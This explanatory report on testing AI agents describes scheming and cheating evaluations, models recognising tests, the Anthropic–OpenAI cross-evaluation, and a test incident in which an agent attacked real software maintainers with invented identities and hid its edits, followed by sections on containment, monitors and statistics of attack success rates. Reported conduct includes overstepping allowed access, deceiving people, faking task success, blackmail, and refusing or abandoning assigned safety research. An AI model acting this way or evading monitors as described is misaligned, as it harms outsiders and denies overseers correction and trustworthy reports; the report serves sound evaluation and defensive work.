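Testers cannot tell why the assistant misbehaved from a single version of this scenario. Suppose it uses the code in 14 of 200 runs. The tester then removes the deadline, and the assistant uses the code in 12 of 200. She puts the deadline back and cuts the claim to $400 so that no approval is needed, and the assistant never uses the code. The need for approval evidently matters, while the difference between 14 and 12 could easily be chance, so the bank would do better to give the assistant a proper way to hand over blocked claims than to soften its deadlines. If the assistant had used the code even for the $400 claim, it would probably have misunderstood what the code was for.

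Putting an agent under strong pressure can bring out conduct that a tester would otherwise never see, but the rate she measures then applies only to agents under that much pressure. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues give an extreme example in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). In a simulated drought, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply, and luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. Its instructions stressed that it had full autonomy. The program running the scenario then added a list of press contacts to the output of one of the model's commands, a step that Bowman and colleagues themselves call "somewhat gratuitous". GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters. The episode shows that the model will do this in some situations, but it gives almost no idea how often this would happen at a real water company.

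An unrealistic scenario can skew the result in either direction. An agent may misbehave more freely if it takes the scenario for a game, since nobody would get hurt, or behave better than usual if it thinks its conduct is being tested. The bank's tester could reveal the test by giving every customer a round balance, or by putting an override code in the first note the assistant opens.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

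AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with research, including safety research. A model that quietly did this work badly could make its successors less safe in ways that are hard to detect. This concern motivated UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for such sabotage: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since replaced all four.

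Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model, the evaluator, played the company's staff and made up the result of every command that the assistant ran. The researchers built each scenario from four settings:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities;
- the activity, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor;
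- whether the model under study was the assistant itself or a different one;
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

The control versions removed one possible cause at a time. One replaced the sensitive aims with routine ones, such as better mathematics. Another had the assistant help change a different model instead of itself. In a third, the researchers deleted a line that told the evaluator to draw out sabotage, after noticing that it led the evaluator to twist harmless tasks. For example, the evaluator had turned a mathematics project into one about solving pupils' homework for them without teaching, which the models sometimes refused.

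Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but people read a sample of the flagged transcripts and judged them all false alarms. In most of them, the model had given a sensible reason for doing something less than ideal.

The researchers did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused, while the other two models refused much less. The refusals were caused by the aim of the research, and removing the threat to the assistant itself made no overall difference. Sometimes a model defended the behaviour that the research was meant to reduce, for example by arguing that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. In other cases it objected to helping train itself without human approval, or considered the change too sweeping. When the models worked alone, they often declared the task finished without attempting it, and sometimes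 gave in after two or three automatic reminders. Sonnet 4.5 also declined to help the researchers format the text of these scenarios.

An open refusal is not sabotage, because the staff can see it and find another way to do the work. But refusals weaken the evidence, because a run that ends in one gives little evidence of whether the model would have done the task badly on purpose. The finding of no sabotage therefore rests on fewer runs than the total. Souly and colleagues also concede that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught, which their scenarios could miss.

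The researchers checked realism more carefully than most testers do. Their earlier simulations had contained suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they copied the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They then re-ran tasks from their own staff's real use of Claude Code in the simulation, and showed models one real and one simulated record at a time. The best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the stakes were so high. More realistic tools and instructions do not help with that, because the high stakes are part of what is being tested.

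The evaluator could also rewind a conversation and try another approach if the model refused or seemed suspicious. This helps a tester find a version that the model takes seriously, but it complicates the count when a model voices suspicion on the first attempt and not on the second. Souly and colleagues counted such cases by the last attempt, by any attempt, and by the average across attempts. Reporting only the last attempt would make the scenarios look more convincing than they were.

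### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

A developer that tests only its own models, with scenarios its own staff devised, can easily miss problems. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, with some filters relaxed, and published the results in August.

OpenAI (2025) used 13 staged environments it designed with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, and ran each task 100 times. In one, the agent can obtain a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor never to use it, and then finds that using it would give a much better outcome. Another gives the agent an impossible programming task to see whether it claims to have finished. In a third, the agent's research funding depends on a test score staying below a threshold, and the agent can plant bugs that lower the score.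 The testers checked whether the agent did what was forbidden and whether it lied about it afterwards.

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least. OpenAI had developed nearly all of the environments using its own smaller models, which should have made its models look worse, yet there was almost no difference between the companies' models. Because a few environments could dominate a model's average, OpenAI also counted the environments that produced no scheming, which seems sensible for anyone reporting such results.

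Even o3 failed badly in some cases. Asked to sort a million numbers in under a millisecond, it identified the task as impossible, planned tests that its program would pass, and claimed success. Its written reasoning stated this plan openly. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret because the model seemed to avoid words associated with lying even while composing a misleading answer.

Anthropic's half of the exercise relied mostly on an automated auditor, a Claude model that held thousands of simulated conversations with each company's models. Bowman and colleagues judged none of the models egregiously misaligned but saw worrying behaviour in all of them. Overall, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. In a staged situation where the model could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

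Those percentages are poor measures of character. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for the two models, and some models that did not blackmail anyone did something else wrong. Anthropic's set-up also required OpenAI's models to issue commands in an unfamiliar format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating the blackmail results as proof that the behaviour exists, not as a ranking. The exchange was more useful for showing each company what it had not thought to test. OpenAI's staff noted that Anthropic had covered subjects such as whistleblowing, which their own usual tests did not.

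### Cheating on ordinary tests

Testers can sometimes observe misconduct without setting up a temptation. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines what models did during "capture the flag" hacking exercises, each of which has rules about what the agent may attack. The institute counts it as cheating when an agent breaks those rules or leaves the scope of the task to reach its goal by a shortcut, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

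Every model the researchers checked tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. Some searched the internet for the solution. Others attacked systems other than the target, including the machine they were running on, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. Cheating rates did not rise or fall consistently with capability, which suggests to the institute that a developer's training methods matter a good deal. The true rates are probably higher, since the automated monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

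Asking models whether they had cheated worked poorly. They did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, was not enough either. The reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

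Cheating also makes test results unreliable, because an agent that finds the answer online may lack the skill being tested. UK AISI staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score. The institute notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

In one case that went further, the institute had mistakenly set up an exercise with no solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's testing systems. A security alert went off and no damage followed, but the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

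### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it voiced suspicion of being tested about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the company's researchers then found patterns of activity inside the network linked to fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. The model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

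A month later Anthropic withheld the full results of three sets of staged scenarios that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. The company explained, in a passage Willison quotes, that the model had clearly recognised all three as tests. The suite consisted of many variants of the same three stories, so Anthropic assumed that the model had recognised them even when it did not say so.

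It is hard to rule out that a model recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic compared what a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, said with its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's digest of the results, reports that about 29% of transcripts had internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. These signs appeared in 6.8% of turns, but the model mentioned a test in only 1.1%, so a tester who relied on the model's words would have missed most of them.

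Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested.

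The fall from 39% to 3.1% has two possible explanations, which would produce the same score. Better training may have taught the models to stay within bounds, in which case the improvement should carry over to real work. Or the newer models may have become better at recognizing tests of their conduct, in which case some of the improvement may not carry over.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model recognises 80% of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those. Its 3.1% would then mean a rate of 15.5% in the scenarios it took for real (3.1 ÷ 0.2), still well below 39%. Recognition would have to cover about 92% of the scenarios to explain the whole fall, assuming that Mythos 5 recognised none. Recognition that frequent is quite possible for current models.

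A model can recognise a test without wishing to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspected that recognising tests simply reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. That would be reassuring about the model's motives, but the bank would still have a problem, because ordinary customers would not seem like testers and so would not prompt the same reminder. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of the model's use inside the company, outside testers and study of the network's internals. Evidence from real use is the most direct way to tell the two explanations apart, unless the model mistakes real use for a test too.

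### A test that reached real people

Most of the scenarios above were harmless because another program simulated the agent's environment. Tests on live networks are riskier. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute noticed data leaving one of its research systems through an anonymity network. The data came from an AI agent under test that was attacking real people.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, which the institute carried out to compare two simulated networks it uses to measure hacking skill. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

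However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents would behave this way.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It researched a public software project's maintainers, submitted a harmful change, and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious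 code.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment built for that purpose. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

The agent deceived people although nobody had told it to. The institute gives several reasons, most of which concern the test. Staff had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The instructions did not rule out deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise could not be solved within its scope. That does not fully explain the misconduct, because some agents misbehaved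 even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The institute had given the agent internet access, so the agent had not escaped from its sandbox. This makes the agent's hacking less alarming but its conduct more so. Any company that gives an agent internet access and a difficult job creates part of the same situation, though usually with the filters on and without instructions to hack anything.

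### Replaying the attack

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the real people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether that was an honest mistake.

When an agent's record grows too long for the model to handle, the system routinely replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful change and removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated. They then made versions with up to 16 added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns without internet access, while a program made up the results of its actions. In a separate test from the same point, they asked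 the model directly about the maintainer.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its conduct did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 statements in place. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

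Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, but it was smaller. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The researchers also counted preparing for an attack as "continuing", which is a broad definition. Every model started from a summary of an attack already under way, which may have made them more likely to continue.

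Järviniemi and colleagues next examined the reasons models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of justification they considered plainly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the date being 2026, even though it was released that year. It gave invalid reasons more often than any other model tested, including less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability does not explain these errors.

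All the invalid reasons pointed towards the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas an honest but careless reasoner should sometimes have erred the other way. The researchers therefore think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task influences what the model concludes from the evidence. They suspect that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete the work, but they had no access to Anthropic's training records and call their evidence for this indirect.

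To see whether the conduct was specific to one incident, they wrote 100 new simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and offered the chance to attack somebody outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
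|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
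| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows that the zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 usually stopped because it judged the attack wrong or out of bounds, whereas GPT-5.5 usually stopped because it could not see a way to carry it out. A more capable model that otherwise behaved like GPT-5.5 might well have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the record grew too long.

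Järviniemi and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of suspicion that can distort such results. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on a real network. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead hold back. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked least, raised it much more often, so the researchers could not say how much of the decline in attacks came from better training.

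Their one firm conclusion was that testers should take misconduct seriously even if the model reasons that nothing is real. Mythos 5 reasoned that way about real people, and OpenAI has found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use, its models state that they are in a simulation.

### The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reached a similar view of the break-ins by its own models and withdrew part of its first account. In July 2026 it had said that its models seemed to attack real organisations because they believed the organisations were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have inferred a model's beliefs from the model's own statements about them.

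Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the incident, without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The company calls this biased reasoning. The other fault it names is recklessness, a readiness to pursue a task even when doing so could cause harm.

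The re-runs also weakened the most encouraging part of the July account. The research model that had stopped when it realised its target was real carried on in most of the re-runs, so its original restraint may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7, which had assumed it had permission to attack, attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that it did not have permission.

In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1% and 0.3% in the institute's 100 scenarios. The results depend so much on the scenario that neither set of figures should be quoted as the rate at which these models misbehave. Anthropic's replica had no solution within the rules, so an agent could only give up or break them.

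Anthropic found some evidence that training helps. Biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and more training on good conduct reduced it on a test the model had not been trained on. But Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The incidents were one reason Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from its models' conduct from "very low" to "low".

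OpenAI also had incidents, including one in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published a short independent investigation of the hack in August. OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during an exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. The models should not have had internet access, and the site had the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues also list incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

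The episodes Anthropic reported in October 2026, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, did not come from hacking exercises, so sealing off only the hacking tests would not have prevented them.

### Keeping a test contained

A tester should assume that the agent will go beyond its instructions, and should limit in advance what it can do. The invented bank should run the staged queue of claims on the same sealed copy of its systems that it uses for its other tests, with a refund tool that records payments without making any. It should not rely on telling the agent to leave live payments alone, because the agent might ignore that instruction.

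Somebody also has to check that the test environment is actually isolated, since Anthropic's exercises were connected to the internet by mistake. A tester can do this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run and again after any change, even if a contractor built the environment.

The UK institute no longer grants internet access by default in these exercises, and staff must now justify each decision to allow it. It is also building finer controls, so that an agent could, for example, download the tools it needs without being able to contact people. The drawback is that a sealed or imitation internet gives the agent another clue that it is in a test. Testers may have to accept somewhat less informative results, because safety has to come first with agents that can deceive strangers.

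Testers should also check the exercise itself. Before each round, a person should solve it by the permitted route, and the instructions should list what is out of bounds. Some testers will want a task with no honest solution, to see whether an agent gives up or cheats, but they should create one only on purpose and in a sealed environment.

A person or program must monitor the test as it runs. The institute's general security monitoring took three days to catch the July attack, and the institute is now building monitors that can flag or block an action as it happens. These monitors should judge what the agent does more than what it says. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught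 the behaviour.

If something does get out of the test environment, the testers should stop every related run, preserve the records and tell the people affected. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing its account, and worked with the site to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users. It then checked past transcripts for similar conduct and had scanned about 40,000 by early August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

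Speed can also lead to mistakes. Anthropic published its July account within a week, but the search behind it had missed the fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. The account's explanation of the models' motives did not hold up either. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered still needs to know at once, but the first notice can be limited to what the agent did, to whom and when. The explanation of why can wait until someone has replayed the records. Both Anthropic and the institute have asked METR for an independent review.

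## Judging attempts and counting successes

A person or a program has to decide which attempts ended in a failure, whether the tester attacks the invented bank's assistant or just leaves an override code within its reach. When failures are rare, a judge that wrongly counts a few attempts as failures can inflate the reported rate several times over. Two teams can also report very different numbers from the same results if they count them differently.

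### Who or what judges an attempt

The cheapest way to judge an attempt is to apply a fixed rule. If the failure is an unauthorised call to the refund tool, a program can check every call in the log against the invented customers' records, with the same result each time. Rules work much less well on language. Some jailbreak studies have searched each reply for stock phrases of refusal and counted any reply without one as a success, so gibberish could count as a successful attack.

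Human experts can judge things that a rule can't, such as whether a reply to a customer who hints at suicide made matters worse. But they are slow. At five minutes each, 600 conversations would take one fraud investigator 50 hours, and she may read less carefully as she goes on.

Most large tests therefore use a second language model as the judge. It receives the failure criterion and the conversation, and returns a verdict within seconds. Its mistakes tend to be systematic. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, which covers recommendations Anthropic published in November 2026, reports that model judges may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from the same company. A judge may also pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning.

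To limit such errors, Anthropic suggests that grant applicants use a different model as the judge from the one under test, and split a complicated criterion into separate pass-or-fail questions. For the bank's suicidal customer, the judge would answer "Did the reply help with self-harm?" and "Did the reply ignore a clear sign of danger?" separately. A judge that gave a single overall mark might let a kind tone make up for a missing crisis line.

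### Checking a judge against people

Testers usually check a model judge against human verdicts, so they first need to know whether the humans agree with one another. The percentage of attempts on which they agree is a poor guide when successes are rare. Suppose two of the bank's investigators each read the same 600 attempts, and each marks 18 as successes. They agree on 582 of the 600, or 97%. But both marked only nine of the same attempts as successes, a third of the 27 that at least one of them marked.

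Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce. Two people who each marked 3% of attempts at random would agree about 94.2% of the time, so the investigators' kappa is

(0.970 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.48,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance. With agreement that low, the criterion isn't ready for a model to apply.

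The bank needs to know what share of real successes the model judge catches and what share of failed attempts it wrongly flags. Overall accuracy doesn't show either. If about 7 of 600 attempts really succeeded, a judge that never flagged anything would be 98.8% accurate. A judge that caught 90% of the successes and wrongly flagged 5% of the failed attempts would be far more useful, but only about 95% accurate.

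A test that produces seven successes doesn't supply enough of them to measure the judge's catch rate, so the testers may have to create more, for example by running known attacks with the filters off. If they label 50 real successes and 200 failed attempts, and the judge catches 45 of the successes and flags 10 of the failed attempts, its measured catch rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%. With samples this small, the true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 78% to 97%, and the false alarm rate from about 2% to 9%. The successes that testers create will also resemble attacks they already know, so the judge may do worse on new ones.

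### Correcting the bank's count

The bank's testers make 600 attempts to get a refund that the bank doesn't owe, counting it as a failure if the assistant either pays the refund or promises it in writing. The judge flags 36 attempts, or 6%. If p is the true success rate, the flags come from two sources, the successes that the judge caught and the failed attempts that it misjudged:

0.06 = 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p).

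Solving for p gives

p = (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.012.

The true success rate is therefore about 1.2%, a fifth of the reported rate. About 7 attempts succeeded. The judge flagged about 6 of them, and its other 30 flags were false alarms.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of failed attempts instead of 5%, the corrected rate nearly doubles to 2.3%. If it wrongly flags 6%, the corrected rate is zero. Even if the bank knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, chance variation among 600 attempts would leave any true rate from zero to about 3.4% plausible.

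A person can fix this by reading the 36 flagged conversations, which takes about three hours. The bank then no longer has to estimate the number of false alarms. If six of the conversations turn out to be real successes, dividing by the 90% catch rate gives about 6.7 successes, or 1.1%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4% to 2.4%. The number of missed successes remains uncertain but is probably small.

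*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic uses to monitor real conversations, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after replying. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A judge with those rates would flag about 11 of the bank's 600 attempts, and about half of those flags would be correct, whereas only 6 of the 36 flags from the bank's judge were correct. When successes are this rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching every success.

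However, Zhang and colleagues measured self-assessment against a classifier that is itself an AI system, so the 78% measures agreement between two automated judges. Anthropic's guidance for grant applicants also warns against having a model assess its own conversations. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because self-assessment gives each conversation a priority score for human review and does not decide how safe the model is. Using the same verdicts to compare Claude with a rival would be much harder to defend.

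### When the judge treats two systems differently

A judge's errors matter more in comparisons when they affect systems unequally, as they often do. Chouldechova and colleagues, whose paper gives the general form of the bank's equation, describe two systems that attackers can each break exactly half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet its errors produce measured success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. It catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

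Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, had a particular safe way of answering that both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook for harm, though they rarely made this mistake with other models. The method of attack can also affect a judge's accuracy. Attacks that add nonsense text to a request may lead a model to reply with nonsense, which some judges count as a success. One research team found that its judge was flagging replies that contained only control markers.

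Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method. A false alarm rate measured on ordinary failed attempts probably underestimates the rate on failed attempts from an automated attack loop, because a loop that searches for high scores also finds attempts that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

Running more attempts doesn't fix any of these problems. If the bank ran 60,000 attempts with its original judge, the flagged rate would settle at about 6%, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, and would still be five times the true rate.

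### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of goals, and the two can differ widely. Suppose the bank's testers pursue 30 goals, such as learning a named person's balance, and word each goal ten ways. If nine of the 300 attempts succeed, spread over six goals, the success rate is 3% of attempts and 20% of goals. The 3% rate applies to a customer who tries once, and the 20% rate to one who tries all ten wordings of a goal.

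Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates usually give the share of goals reached, despite the name, and that studies differ in what they count as reaching a goal. A rate estimates a definite probability only if the testers have fixed the goals, the criterion for success and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries. Comparisons of these rates often make a mistake similar to preferring a new medical treatment because more of its patients were alive after two years than the old treatment's patients were after three.

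An attack success rate can be misleading if the test requests aren't harmful. One large comparison of jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The comparison had reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time on political requests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's rules. Only one of the ten requests in that category clearly broke the rules, while seven were borderline and two were fine, yet a model that answered all ten would score 100% on unsafe behaviour.

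Even when the goals, judge and number of tries are the same, a difference in results may be due to chance. If the bank compares models from two suppliers and 12 of 300 attempts succeed on one and 6 of 300 on the other, it has only weak evidence that the second is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 4% and 2%, it would need about 1,100 attempts on each model.

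### One try against 392

The most striking mistake that Chouldechova and colleagues examine involves Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. The model is out of date, but the same mistake would mislead people just as easily today. Huang and colleagues had proposed a jailbreak that asks the model for many answers, without any clever wording, while varying the settings that control how randomly it chooses its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for a leading rival method that searches automatically for text to add to the request.

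For each request, Huang and colleagues took eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that one. The rival method spent 500 steps improving its added text but then got a single answer. If a request works just 1 time in 100, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

So the 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single answer is. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but this comparison can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have taken the best of 392 texts that the rival method produced along the way.

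They then repeated part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests, taking 49 answers to each under every setting. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed around 20% under nearly all settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose as the settings became more random.

This is possible because the same average can come from different spreads of successes across requests. If 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If every request works one time in five, a single try still succeeds 20% of the time, but 49 tries succeed at least once on nearly every request. Llama 2 moved some way from the first pattern towards the second as its settings became more random, so repeated tries raised the success rate more.

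Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating a plain request. The study with the 160 requests had given each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries, but its baseline, the plain requests, got only one. With one try, plain requests succeeded on 31% of goals with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times under a highly random setting, the rate was 83%. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

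The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. But if a method doesn't beat plain repetition with the same number of tries, its results don't show that the added technique helps. A security firm that offers the bank a new attack tool should have to show that the tool beats plain repetition in this comparison.

### What retries do to a small rate

The bank's corrected rate of 1.2% looks reassuring until someone tries repeatedly. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k for k independent tries, applies to attackers as well as testers. For an attacker with 100 tries, it gives

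1 − (1 − 0.012)^100 ≈ 0.70.

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 11% with ten tries and about 97% with 300. After a person read the flags, the success rate per try could still be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.4%, so an attacker with 100 tries has between about a 33% and a 91% chance.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Suppose instead that the bank's 600 attempts were 30 wordings, each sent 20 times, and that all seven successes came from one wording, which works 35% of the time. The average is still about 1.2%. An attacker who picks a wording at random for each of 100 tries has about a 70% chance of success, as the formula gives. One who picks a single wording at random and sends it 100 times succeeds only if it is the one that works, a 1 in 30 chance. Someone who has read about the right wording on a forum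 will almost certainly succeed within ten tries.

All three attackers face the same assistant with the same average rate, so the bank should report the rate for each wording alongside the average. It should worry most about the worst wording, since attackers share what works.

Tries can depend on one another in other ways. Repeating a message is pointless if a filter always gives the same verdict on it. If a bank locks an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker with only one account gets five tries instead of 100, and his chance of success falls to about 6%. But an attacker who improves his tries by learning from each refusal does better than the formula predicts.

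### What a clean result allows

If testers see no failures in n independent attempts, they can't conclude that the true failure rate is zero. The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit of 3/n for that rate.

The rule follows from asking which rate would make a clean result surprising. With true rate p, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

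p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. If the true rate were any higher than this, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit, which would also depend on how likely the testers thought various rates were beforehand.

The table combines the rule with the formula for retries. The last column assumes that the true rate equals the limit and that the attacker's tries are independent.

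| Clean attempts | Highest rate consistent with the result | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

So even if none of the 300 attempts in the bank's plan succeeds, the system could still have a weakness that a persistent attacker would find more often than not. To claim that someone with 100 tries has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the bank would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, which would require automated testing.

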